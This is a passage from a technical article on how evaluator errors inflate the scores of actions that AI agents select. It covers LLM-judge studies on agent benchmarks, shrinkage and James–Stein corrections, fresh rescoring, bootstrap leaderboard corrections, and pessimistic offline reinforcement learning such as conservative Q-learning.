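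The full method reached a success rate of 86.5% on Terminal-Bench. A perfect judge could reach 98.9% by choosing from all the runs on the benchmark's public leaderboard, but that pool includes runs by many agents. The 12.4-point difference therefore doesn't measure the judge's errors on its own pool.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, examined this method's scores on 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, each with five runs that included both successes and failures. Of the 180 scores, 139 lay between 0.45 and 0.55. The top run outscored the second by a median of 0.049, and by less than 0.02 on 14 tasks. The highest-scoring run had succeeded on 24 of the 36 tasks.

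The formula may partly explain the narrow range. Kwok and colleagues scale the judge's grades to between 0 and 1 and use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the difference between two runs into a probability. Even the largest possible difference gives a probability of only 73%. If Sun and colleagues' figures are averages of these probabilities, as their range suggests, every run must have scored between 0.27 and 0.73. A score of 0.55 would then mean an average lead of about 0.2 in scaled grades, not a 55% chance of success. Small leads make the choice sensitive to error, but the scores don't estimate the chance of success, so we can't tell from them how inflated the winners are.

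Sun and colleagues' alternative checks what each run produced. One language model breaks the run into specific claims, and another lists the task's requirements without seeing the agent's account of its work. Other models then propose tests, carry them out in a copy of the final environment and review the evidence. A test that can't run never counts as a pass. This system succeeded on 30 of the 36 tasks, compared with 24 for the scoring method using the same underlying model.

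The comparison somewhat favours the new system. It counted a task as a success if any of the runs tied for the top rank had passed, and the new system's few verdict categories produce ties more easily than fine-grained scores do. A real agent would have to choose one of the tied runs. Kwok and colleagues' best published version, which used a different model as judge, had also succeeded on about 28 of these tasks.

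In two of the six failures, the system overrated a failed run, giving it the highest verdict because the checks relied on files or settings that the agent had left behind. In two others, the system rejected the only successful run after reading a requirement too literally, and in the last two it couldn't carry out the decisive tests. Nothing in these cases links the overestimates to unusual actions.

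The benchmark's official tests can also pass incorrect programs. In one task, an agent had to write a fast program for finding an eigenvalue and eigenvector of a matrix, and its program passed the tests. Sun and colleagues' system tried thousands of other matrices and found a valid input on which rounding errors made the program's answer wrong. If an evaluator rejected this run, the official standard would still count the rejection as a mistake.

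Connecting the same system to an agent while it worked let the agent correct mistakes before finishing, and raised the number of Terminal-Bench tasks it completed from 63 to 73 out of 87. But this took about ten times as long, and Sun and colleagues didn't test whether the ordinary agent could have done as well with the extra time.

### Many flawed runs and one sound one

*Time to REFLECT* tests judges with runs whose flaws are known in advance. The runs come from agents that search for information and write reports, and a language model planted one flaw in a copy of each. The judge had to give the original a strictly higher score. The highest accuracy was 45.7% for flaws in reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for the final report. Because ties count as mistakes, results below 50% aren't necessarily worse than guessing. The judge Qwen3-32B got none of 140 reasoning cases right, far more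 likely because it gave tied scores than because it consistently preferred the flawed run.

The judges were less accurate with larger sets in tests that used four to seven flawed versions of each run. Their accuracy fell most for flaws in the agent's reasoning and tool use, which a judge can find only by comparing long records, and less for flaws in the final report.

The judge found flaws more easily when it examined individual steps instead of the whole run. GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning flaws rose from 37.1% to 55.7%. Choosing steps in advance shares this advantage, because the judge has less to read at a time. But the judges in this test could read what each tool had returned, while a critic choosing an agent's next action has to decide before seeing the result. The planted flaws were also small, realistic edits to otherwise identical runs, which may be harder to tell apart than an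 agent's independent attempts.

### A fixed judge and a changing agent

A judge that works well for one version of an agent may make different mistakes with the next. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, collected patches from 35 versions of a coding agent on the same 250 software issues and had three language models judge whether each patch was correct. The project's tests determined whether a patch was actually correct. Among patches for the same issues that failed the tests, the judges more often accepted those from more capable versions.

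Li then repeated the test with eight versions of OpenHands, another coding agent. The judges tended to wrongly accept a larger share of failures from versions with higher success rates, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. They were also worse at telling the stronger versions' successes from their failures. On a separate set of web tasks attempted by four agents, all 15 evaluators accepted the strongest agent's failures more often than the other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 5.0 points on average.

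These results show directly that a fixed judge overrates some agents' failed work more than others'. They don't show that novelty is the cause, because a strong agent's failures may simply look more like successes. The results also cover all the agents' attempts, not only the winners of a best-of-n selection. Li tested one possible explanation by showing the judges the agent's final message along with the patch, and found no evidence that this made them accept more failures.

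Correcting the judge's errors with data from an old version can make matters worse. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of the old version's correct patches and 30% of its wrong ones. If it accepts a fraction $r$ of all patches, the standard estimate of the true success rate is

$$\frac{r - 0.30}{0.80 - 0.30}.$$

Now suppose both versions succeed half the time, but the judge accepts 40% of the new version's wrong patches. It accepts 55% of the old version's patches and 60% of the new version's, so the new version appears 5 points better. The correction gives 50% for the old version and 60% for the new one, which doubles the false improvement to 10 points. In Li's data, reusing the old version's correction increased the average error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The 19.5-point figure is uncertain because, in about a quarter of the resampled datasets used to check it, the correction failed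 for at least one comparison.

A developer can avoid this problem by checking a sample of the new version's work independently, but the judge then saves little effort. When Li had true results for 80 tasks from both versions, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only 5%.

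## Shrinking scores and scoring the winner afresh

Checking a sample of an agent's finished work reveals a judge's errors only after the agent has acted, but a developer can also correct the scores beforehand by pulling each one towards a typical value. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and it can change which action wins. The developer can also let the agent choose as before and then score the winning action again, with fresh data or a different evaluator. This gives a better estimate of the action's quality but doesn't change the choice.

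### Why a corrected score survives selection

The corrected score $\hat q_i$ given earlier for the Gaussian model follows from Bayes' rule. With true qualities of mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and before anyone sees the score, the probability density of a quality $q$ is proportional to $e^{-(q-\mu)^2/2\tau^2}$. If the quality is $q$, the density of the score $s_i$ is proportional to $e^{-(s_i-q)^2/2\sigma_i^2}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its error. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, and the product is another bell curve. Its peak, which is also its mean, lies where the pull towards $\mu$ balances the pull towards $s_i$:

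$$\frac{q-\mu}{\tau^2} = \frac{s_i-q}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Solving for $q$ gives the corrected score:

$$\hat q_i = \mu + w_i\,(s_i-\mu), \qquad w_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}.$$

The weight $w_i$ runs from 0 for scores that are pure noise to 1 for scores without error.

Smith and Winkler proposed this kind of correction in 2006. An unbiased score is right on average among actions of the same quality, whereas a corrected score is right on average among actions with the same scores. In symbols, $\mathbb{E}[q_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_n] = \hat q_i$. The agent picks the winner by looking at the scores, so fixing the scores also fixes the winner. The equation then holds for the winner as it does for any other candidate, and averaging over all possible scores gives

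$$\mathbb{E}[\hat q_{\text{winner}} - q_{\text{winner}}] = 0.$$

The proof works for any rule that uses only these scores, including a threshold.

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, prove a general version of this result for online experiments, in which a company tries a product change on some of its users. In 10,000 simulated experiments with a correct prior, the raw estimates of the selected changes were too high, while the corrected estimates had errors centred on zero whatever the selection threshold. The guarantee holds when a company tests many different changes and keeps the best, but not when it tests a single change repeatedly and reports only the successful tests. An agent would make the same mistake if it asked a judge to grade one edit ten times and kept only the highest grade, because the formula would ignore the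 evidence from the other nine.

### Reversing a familiar and an unfamiliar edit

The familiar and unfamiliar edits from earlier had errors with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. With a prior mean of 0.5 and a prior standard deviation of 0.2, their scores change as follows:

| | Familiar edit | Unfamiliar edit |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Weight | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Corrected score | 0.60 | 0.56 |

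The familiar edit now wins. If scores can't exceed 1, the unfamiliar edit's corrected score can't exceed 0.57, so it couldn't beat the familiar edit whatever its uncorrected score.

In the original example, the familiar edit had a quality of 0.6 and the unfamiliar one 0.4. Ranking by corrected score picks the wrong edit 19% of the time instead of 35%, which cuts the average regret from 0.07 to 0.04. The result is the same if the two qualities are swapped, because both are equally far from the prior mean. A ban on unfamiliar edits would have a regret of 0.20 after the swap, so shrinkage is the safer rule for an agent that doesn't know which edit is better.

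Shrinkage doesn't always favour the familiar action. If the familiar edit scores only 0.45, its corrected score is 0.46, and the unfamiliar edit wins with any raw score above 0.21. A noisy score is weak evidence whether it is high or low, so the formula treats a poorly understood action as roughly average. Ranking by a lower bound would instead penalise the action for its uncertainty.

### Learning the prior from the scores

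An agent isn't given the values of $\mu$ and $\tau$, but empirical Bayes can estimate them from the scores themselves. A reader's puzzle in the comments on lukeprog's blog post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and one has an accurate label of 50. Each of the other nine labels differs from the number of coins in its box by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Those labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54.

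The nine labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves only 5.0 for real differences between the boxes. The weight is therefore 5.0/71.5, or 0.07, and the box marked 60 has a corrected value of 49.4. The box marked 50 is the better choice. Each of the other nine actually held 45 coins.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, call this approach the Bayesian analogue of the James–Stein estimator, which dates from 1961. For $n$ scores with average $\bar s$ and normal errors of the same known size, one version of that estimator is

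$$\hat q_i = \bar s + \left(1 - \frac{(n-3)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_j (s_j-\bar s)^2}\right)(s_i-\bar s).$$

With four or more candidates, the James–Stein estimator has a lower total squared error on average than the raw scores, whatever the true qualities are, and it needs no prior. But this guarantee covers only the total over all candidates, so the estimate for the winner may not improve. For the nine boxes, the James–Stein weight is 0.30 instead of 0.07. The box marked 60 then has a corrected value of 52.0 and beats the box marked 50. Two reasonable estimates of the same weight lead to opposite choices because nine noisy scores give little information about how much the boxes really differ.

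Tweedie's formula, which the statistician Bradley Efron applied to selection bias in 2011, drops the assumption that qualities follow a bell curve. Let $f(s)$ be the density of scores across all candidates. If the errors are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, differentiating $f$ gives $f'(s) = -f(s)\,(s - \mathbb{E}[q \mid s])/\sigma^2$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s + \sigma^2\,\frac{f'(s)}{f(s)}.$$

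The correction depends only on how quickly scores become rarer around $s$. Where high scores quickly become rarer, luck has raised most of them a lot, so the formula lowers them sharply. When $f$ is itself a bell curve, the formula reduces to the one with the weight $w_i$. However, the winner's score lies in the upper tail, where scores are sparse, so estimating the slope there takes many scores.

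### Why the prior is hard to get right for an agent

An agent usually has only a handful of candidates per step. Suppose quality and error vary equally, so the correct weight is 0.5. In 26% of cases with five candidates, and 39% with three, the scores are less spread out than error alone would be expected to make them. The estimate of $\tau$ is then zero, every corrected score equals the average, and the agent has no basis for choosing. Berman and his co-authors warn that the estimate is noisy with few options, and that shrinking towards the average can undervalue an option that is far better than the rest.

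A developer can get more data by pooling scores from many tasks, but this brings in differences between tasks. In Landesberg's main test, 19% of the variance in the trusted labels lay between answers to the same prompt. If the error variance is equally large, the correct weight for comparing answers to one prompt is 0.50. A prior that mixes all the prompts gives 0.84 and leaves most of the inflation in place. Subtracting each task's average before pooling avoids this mistake.

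The formula also needs each candidate's error size, which is least certain for unfamiliar actions. If a developer assumes that the unfamiliar edit's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, like the familiar one's, its score of 0.90 shrinks only to 0.82, and the unfamiliar edit wins easily. Estimates of error size based on repeated scoring or on disagreement between evaluators can both be too low.

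The prior may come from routine actions and be wrong for the case at hand. Suppose the usual repairs succeed half the time, but for one bug the familiar edit has a true value of 0.7 and the unfamiliar one 0.9. An agent that ranks by raw score takes the better edit 65% of the time. If it first shrinks the scores toward a prior mean of 0.5, it takes the better edit only 16% of the time.

Mudd and colleagues found related problems in their simulations. When the true effects had much heavier tails than the prior assumed, ordinary shrinkage did worse than the raw estimates. They also compared methods on 167 real experiments at Meta that the company had repeated on new samples. Measured against the repeats, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12%, although it lowered the estimates of the strongest changes too much. Their hybrid method reduced the error by 21%. It replaces the prior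 variance $\tau^2$ with

$$v_i = \frac{(s_i-\mu)^2 + \tau^2}{4},$$

so that the further a result lies from the mean, the less it shrinks.

The hybrid method suits experiments that average over hundreds of units, where a huge measurement error is unlikely and an extreme result is usually real. It could be dangerous with a reward model, whose extreme scores may come from a flaw. With $\tau = \sigma = 1$, a score of 10 above the mean keeps 5 points of its lead under ordinary shrinkage and 9.6 under the hybrid method. If the lead came from a flaw, the action would still win under both methods, and the hybrid method would also report its score as almost fully reliable.

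### A bias that more comparisons can't reveal

Shrinkage assumes that errors average zero for actions of any given quality. A judge that favours long explanations breaks this assumption. If the judge puts one edit ahead of another because its explanation is longer, and both scores have the same assumed error size, both scores shrink by the same proportion and the overrated edit stays ahead.

A natural repair is to estimate the bias and subtract it. Let $x_i$ be 1 if an answer contains elaborate wording and 0 otherwise. Adding a bias $c$ for elaboration and a preference $\kappa$ for the answer shown first to the Bradley–Terry formula gives

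$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-[\,q_a - q_b + c\,(x_a-x_b) + \kappa\,]\big)}.$$

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons can't determine $c$. Raising the quality of every elaborate answer by $\delta$ and lowering $c$ by $\delta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a judge that prefers elaborate answers because they are better produces the same verdicts as one that prefers them for their style. Comparisons can determine the position preference $\kappa$, because the judge can see the same two answers in both orders.

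The researchers confirmed this with real verdicts. When they changed $c$ and refitted everything else in 48 sets of comparisons, the fit to the data didn't change. Using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. A prior on $c$ does produce an answer, but only by assuming that quality and elaboration are unrelated. Empirical Bayes can't help, since it only picks a different prior.

The correction therefore works when the assumption is true. In one test, the researchers built sets of 30 answers in which elaboration was unrelated to quality, and asked judges to pick the best five. Llama-3.1-8B found 50% of them without the correction and 82% with it. Four other inexpensive judges gained 20 to 27 percentage points, while most of the strongest judges already found all five. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries where people rate longer ones more highly, the correction lowered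 the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%.

Xu and colleagues describe two ways to get the missing information. One is to obtain a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with them at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. Across 6,000 such decisions on sets where the correction would do harm, this check wrongly approved it twice with five labels and never with ten or more. The other is to show the judge a short and an elaborate version of the same content. Quality is then equal by design, so any preference must come from bias. A developer could do this for a coding agent by showing the judge one edit with and without its explanation. Both methods address only biases that somebody has thought to look for.

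### Scoring the winner again

Scoring the winner afresh needs no prior. The agent picks the action with the highest first score, and a second evaluator then scores that action. If the second evaluator's errors average zero and are independent of the first's, the new score is unbiased, because the agent didn't use it to choose the action. Double Q-learning applies the same idea to a critic's training labels.

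The new score stays unbiased only if the agent doesn't also use it to choose. If the agent rejects any winner whose second score is low and moves to the runner-up until one passes, the passing score will be too high on average, just as the first one was.

When the amount of data is fixed, setting some aside to score the winner afresh leaves less for choosing it. Suppose a developer can run each of two edits 20 times, and their true success rates are 60% and 40%. A developer who chooses using all the runs will pick the worse edit about 10% of the time, compared with about 18% if they save half the runs for an unbiased estimate. Berman and colleagues derive this trade-off for experiments with two options and conclude that a decision-maker who cares only about regret should use all the data to choose. Cross-fitting, which swaps the two halves and averages the results, makes the estimate less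 noisy, but each choice still relies on half the data.

Programs that search for good prompts add a further difficulty because they keep reusing the same test questions. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) freeze the shortlist once the search ends, then repeatedly split the questions, choosing a winner on one part and scoring it on the other. In their tests on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, reporting the score used to choose the winner could change the conclusion about what to deploy.

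Fresh scoring fails to the extent that the two evaluators make the same mistakes. In the Gaussian model, if their errors are equally large and have a correlation of $r$, the second score is inflated by $r$ times as much as the first. This commonly happens when the same judge scores the winner again, because its systematic error repeats. In the earlier example with ten candidates, where systematic and random error were equally large, the winner's first score was too high by 1.78, and a second score from the same judge would still be too high by 0.89.

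A different model may not be independent enough. Of the 15 judges that Xu and colleagues tested, 13 favoured elaborate answers, though most of the strongest judges did so only slightly. Zhou's three judges also accepted the same wrong programs far more often than chance would explain. The most independent check is one that doesn't depend on reading the action, such as running tests the agent hasn't seen. That check may come too late if the agent can't undo the action.

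Knowing a judge's error rates does not replace fresh scoring either. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels to correct the share of answers that a judge accepts, with the same formula as in the example of a judge and two agent versions. It also gives confidence intervals that account for having few labels. The correction works when the answers were not selected using the judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of working edits and 30% of broken ones, and half of all edits work. If the agent proposes five edits and takes one that the judge accepts, it finds one 99% of the time. The formula then gives a success rate of 115%, when the true rate is 74%. The judge has accepted nearly all the broken edits among the winners, rather than 30% of them, so its ordinary error rates no longer apply. A developer would have to label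 a sample of winners instead.

### How the corrections compare

The best direct comparisons select AI models, treatments or prompts. Nobody in these studies corrected the scores of an agent's actions, so the results carry over only as far as the situations are alike. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied leaderboards, where the model with the highest score on a set of tasks takes first place. They simulated 100 leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, with 173 models and 472 tasks each. The table gives the average error left in the winner's score and its typical size (root mean squared error), both in percentage points:

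| Correction | Inflation left | Share removed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | – | 1.97 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 22% | 1.75 |
| Standard bootstrap | 0.46 | 68% | 1.62 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 85% | 1.55 |
| Sample splitting | 0.06 | 96% | 1.64 |

The bootstrap estimates inflation by repeating the selection on resampled tasks. It draws a new set of tasks from the original ones, allowing repeats, and finds the model that wins on that set. It then records how far the winner's score on the new set exceeds its score on the original tasks, and averages this excess over thousands of draws. The standard version draws as many tasks as there were originally. It treats the observed gaps between models as real, although many are luck, so it underestimates how much luck affects which model wins. The m-out-of-N version draws fewer tasks, about 255 of the 472, which makes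 chance matter more in each draw. It then scales the result back to the full number of tasks.

Sample splitting left almost no inflation, but its estimates varied more across leaderboards than those of the m-out-of-N bootstrap, so its typical error was slightly larger. On 14 real benchmarks, the researchers chose models on half of the tasks and checked them on the other half. The bootstrap reduced the average size of the winner's bias from 2.38 to 0.73 points, but it overcorrected on some benchmarks, including one with only 50 airline service tasks.

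Empirical Bayes lowered the winner's score by only 0.32 points on average, but this does not show that shrinkage in general is weak. The method fitted a single prior to all 173 models, from the weakest to the strongest, although only a few leading models with similar scores had a realistic chance of winning. A prior fitted to that group would probably have been narrower and shrunk the winner's score more. Pooling an agent's easy and hard tasks likewise makes the prior too wide.

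All these methods corrected the score of the same winner, so none of them reduced regret. *The Leaderboard Lottery* reports that, in data modelled on another leaderboard, the reported winner was truly the best model only 0% to 58% of the time. It proposes reporting a set of plausible winners. An agent with such a set could take the action in it that is easiest to undo.

Berman and colleagues found no correction that was best for every purpose. In simulations with two treatments, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner when the treatments were equally good or close. When they were far apart, the raw estimate needed no correction. The researchers also simulated data like that from a commercial testing platform, with two to ten options, most of which had no effect. There, shrinkage gave the lowest squared error with few options and the bootstrap did with many, but choosing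 by the raw averages still gave the lowest regret. Shrinkage can improve the choice when some scores are noisier than others, but this simulation didn't test that because every option received about the same amount of data.

A bootstrap needs many separate results for each candidate, but an agent's judge may give each action only one score. A developer could instead subtract an amount calculated from the number of candidates, though that number is misleading when candidates are similar. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) found that choosing the best of 100 prompts on 100 questions overstated the winner's accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points. Pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones, because prompts tended to get the same questions right.

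Correcting for the full number of prompts overshot so far that it was worse than no correction. The earlier bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ roughly halves, from $3.1\sigma$ to $1.6\sigma$, when the number of candidates falls from 108 to 3.5. No method in the comparison had a lower mean squared error than correcting for the effective number. Prompts written by a language model were the least varied, and 100 of them added about as much variety as two to four independent ones. An agent's proposals usually come from one model too, so counting them may greatly overstate how much selection has taken place.

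## Ranking actions by a pessimistic lower bound

Shrinkage needs a prior, and developers often lack a reliable one, especially for unfamiliar actions. Pessimism needs something else: a limit on how wrong each score can be. The agent subtracts that limit, the penalty $\Gamma_i$, from each score and takes the action with the highest result:

$$w = \arg\max_i\,(s_i - \Gamma_i).$$

If the evaluator never overrates an action by more than its penalty, then $s_i - \Gamma_i$ is a lower bound on the action's quality. Like shrinkage, pessimism affects the choice only when some scores are less reliable than others.

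### Why only the best action needs good data

Suppose every score is within its penalty of the true quality. Write $b$ for the truly best action and $w$ for the one the rule picks. Then

$$q_b - q_w \;\le\; q_b - (s_w - \Gamma_w) \;\le\; q_b - (s_b - \Gamma_b) \;\le\; 2\Gamma_b.$$

The first step holds because $w$ is worth at least its lower bound, and the second because $w$ has the highest lower bound. The third holds because the evaluator underrates $b$ by at most $\Gamma_b$. Regret is therefore at most twice the penalty at the best action. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, call this inequality folklore because they couldn't find where it first appeared.

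This limit on regret doesn't depend on the other actions' penalties, which must be true limits on the evaluator's error but can be as large as needed. Regret can be small even when the best action $b$ is poorly measured, as long as another action $a$ is well measured and nearly as good, since the same steps limit regret to $(q_b - q_a) + 2\Gamma_a$.

An agent that picks by raw score has a weaker guarantee. Its regret is at most $\Gamma_b + \Gamma_w$, where $w$ could be any action that might get the highest score. If the best edit has a penalty of 0.05 and some of the others have 0.50, the limit is 0.10 for the pessimistic rule and 0.55 for the raw score. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, attribute the difference to overrating being more harmful than underrating. One badly overrated option can ruin the choice, while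 an underrated one does no harm as long as the evaluator scores some other good option accurately. They expect raw scores to do badly on most real tasks, because bad policies far outnumber good ones and no dataset is large enough to measure them all.

The penalties must hold for all candidates at once, so they have to grow with the size of the pool. For $k$ actions with normal errors, a penalty of $\sigma_i\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$ ensures that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the evaluator overrates none of them by more. For ten actions and $\delta = 0.1$, that is three standard deviations. Suppose an agent chooses between one familiar edit, whose score has an error of standard deviation 0.1, and nine equally good unfamiliar ones, with 0.5. In one case the familiar edit is worth 0.6 and the others 0.4, and in the other case these values are swapped:

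| Penalty | Wrong choices if the familiar edit is better | Wrong choices if the unfamiliar edits are better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | under 1% |
| 1 standard deviation | 66% | 3% |
| 2 standard deviations | 20% | 34% |
| 3 standard deviations | 3% | 80% |

With a penalty of three standard deviations, the agent almost always chooses the familiar edit when it is better, but it usually misses the unfamiliar edits when they are better. The guarantee still holds when it misses them, but it only limits regret to 3.0, twice the best action's penalty of 1.5, which is too loose to be useful.

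### Pessimistic value iteration

A critic trained by Q-learning passes its highest scores back as labels for earlier actions. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtract the penalty before that happens. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step of the task and works backwards. At each step it does the following for every situation and action:

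1. It estimates the immediate reward plus the value of the next situation from the recorded data.
2. It subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty of that estimate.
3. It cuts the result off at zero and at the largest reward still obtainable.

The agent takes the action with the highest result, which becomes the value of the situation and enters the labels one step earlier.

If the penalty $\Gamma_t$ limits the error of the estimate at every step $t$, for every situation and action, the expected total reward falls short of the best policy's by at most

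$$2\sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\text{best policy}}\big[\Gamma_t(h_t, a_t)\big],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. The average runs over the situations and actions that the best policy would meet. As in the single choice, gaps in the data elsewhere don't matter. Jin and colleagues separate the loss of an ordinary algorithm into a part due to limited data about the best policy and a part they call spurious correlation. The latter arises because the same data determine both the errors and the choice, so it is the optimizer's curse under another name. The penalty removes it from the bound, but no algorithm can avoid the loss from limited data.

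An algorithm that can count how often each action occurs in each situation can base the penalty on that count. In a version given in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021), the penalty for an action with $n$ records is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the records halves the penalty. An action with no records gets the same penalty as an action with one.

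The guarantee weakens over long tasks because the penalties add up. If the total reward for a 40-step task is at most 1, an average penalty of 0.0125 per step raises the limit on the loss to 1, which guarantees nothing. Measuring a 50% success rate to within a standard deviation of 0.0125 takes 1,600 records of the same action in the same situation. Actual losses may be far smaller than this limit.

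Pessimism can also compound, as overestimation does. In the earlier chain of three situations, where every action has a 50% chance of success, Q-learning valued the first situation at 0.85. Subtracting one standard deviation from every score gives 0.52 at C, 0.53 at B and 0.55 at A. Subtracting two standard deviations gives 0.42 at C, 0.33 at B and 0.25 at A. An agent with the larger penalty would usually prefer a safe route known to succeed 40% of the time, reducing its chance of success by 10 percentage points.

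Later theory has sharpened these results. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Steier (2025), reports that researchers have settled how much data offline learning needs in the worst case when an algorithm stores a separate estimate for each situation and action. The amount grows with a number that measures how poorly the data cover the target policy. If that number is infinite, no algorithm can reliably improve on the existing behaviour without further assumptions.

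### Conservative Q-learning

A neural network critic seldom sees exactly the same situation twice, so it has no counts from which to calculate a penalty. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built the pessimism into the critic's training instead. In the main version of conservative Q-learning (CQL), the critic minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_h\Big[\ln\sum_a e^{Q(h,a)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\,Q(h,a)\Big] \;+\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(h,a)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

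The logarithm is a soft version of the maximum, and minimising it lowers all the scores, the highest ones most. The term after it has a minus sign, so training raises the scores of actions in the data. The squared term moves the score of each recorded action towards its label $y$, as in ordinary training. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pessimism.

Suppose the critic gives 0.9 to an action missing from the data and 0.6 to the only recorded one. The soft maximum pushes these scores down with strengths of 0.57 and 0.43, and the next term pushes the recorded action's score up with a strength of 1. The net effect is to lower the unrecorded action's score and raise the recorded one's equally. Labels soon keep the recorded action's score steady, but the unrecorded action has no label to stop its score from falling. CQL thus penalises unfamiliar actions without measuring how uncertain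 their scores are.

An earlier variant in the same paper only lowers scores. With a large enough $\alpha$, every score falls below its true value. The fuller version, which also raises the scores of recorded actions, is less pessimistic. It guarantees only that the average score of the actions the policy takes is below its true value. Kumar and colleagues proved these results for critics that store a separate number for each state and action, and for some simple function classes, but not for deep networks in general.

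They then checked the scores of trained networks on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. The table gives the predicted value of the learned policy minus its actual value, so positive numbers are overestimates. BEAR is an older method that keeps the policy close to the data:

| Source of data | CQL | Variant that only lowers scores | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
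| Half-trained and expert agents | −43 | −151 | 3.7 million | 24,000 | 66 |
| An agent's training history | −11 | −23 | 15 million | 2,500 | 1,400 |
| Half-trained agent | −7 | −157 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4 |

Taking the lowest of 20 critics' scores still gave scores that were far too high, probably because the critics made similar errors and those errors fed back into training through the labels. CQL's scores were too low in all three cases, but much closer to the true values.

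CQL's 2020 benchmark results were strongest on mixed data. On D4RL's scale, where 100 is an expert, CQL scored 98.7 for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, with data from half-trained and expert agents. The best of the five other methods scored 11.3. With random and expert data for Hopper, the scores were 110.5 and 11.1. On data from a single policy, CQL was usually about level with the best alternative. On the Atari game Q\*bert, with 1% of an agent's recorded experience, CQL scored 14,012 points and the better of two other methods scored 384. With 10% of the experience, another method scored higher than CQL on two of five Atari games. Newer methods have since beaten several of these results.

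### How a method can be too conservative

CQL's penalty depends on how far the new policy moves away from the data. Kumar and colleagues proved that the fuller method in effect maximises the estimated return minus $\alpha$ times

$$D = \sum_a \pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right),$$

averaged over situations and scaled up for tasks with many steps. Here $\pi(a)$ is the new policy's probability of taking an action and $\beta(a)$ is the action's share of the data. $D$ is zero for a policy that copies the data and large for one that often takes rare actions.

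Suppose a dataset contains unlimited records of two repairs. The usual one makes up 95% of the records and works 50% of the time, and the unusual one makes up 5% and works 80% of the time. Both success rates are known exactly, so the agent should always choose the unusual repair. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the policy that maximises the penalised return chooses it only 19% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.01$, this rises to 76%, and it reaches 100% only when $\alpha$ is at or below 0.0075. The penalty discourages an action for being rare in the data, even after thousands of records have shown that it is better.

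Buckman and colleagues' main objection to methods that penalise departures from the data, among which they count CQL, is that the penalty stays fixed as data accumulate, whereas a penalty based on real uncertainty would disappear. Kumar and colleagues point out that less pessimism is enough when there is more data, so a developer could lower $\alpha$. Buckman and colleagues reply that finding the right value by trial requires running the policies, which offline learning doesn't allow, and that any principled way to calculate it would need an estimate of uncertainty. They also conceded in 2020 that nobody could yet compute such an estimate well for neural networks.

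Their own experiments include a failure of this kind. They trained agents on 500,000 recorded steps from each of several small video games, with data ranging from near-perfect to random play. The raw-score method did badly on near-perfect data, which contained little about other ways of playing. The pessimistic method imitated good players and improved somewhat on weaker ones. On Freeway, however, it barely improved on imitation, while the raw-score method played almost perfectly with moderately random data.

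Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested CQL on datasets of a million steps that mixed expert and random behaviour. CQL's performance fell as the random share rose from 50% to 90%, even though the 90% dataset still contained 100,000 expert steps. Their modified version weakens the pessimism by pushing up recorded actions' scores more strongly, and it also gives more weight to rare kinds of record. It raised the agent's score from 58.0 to 96.8 on data from a half-trained Hopper, but lowered it from 153.9 to 108.3 on expert data for Walker2d. Because the modified version made two changes, the gains can't be attributed to weaker pessimism alone. When the researchers weakened the pessimism too far, the critic's scores grew without limit and the agent earned almost no reward.

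### Pessimism and shrinkage on the same two edits

Shrinkage and pessimism both distrust uncertain scores, but they can choose differently. Take a familiar edit with a score of 0.45 and an unfamiliar one with 0.80, whose errors have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. The prior mean is 0.5 and the prior standard deviation 0.2, as before:

| | Familiar edit | Unfamiliar edit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
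| Raw score | 0.45 | 0.80 | Unfamiliar |
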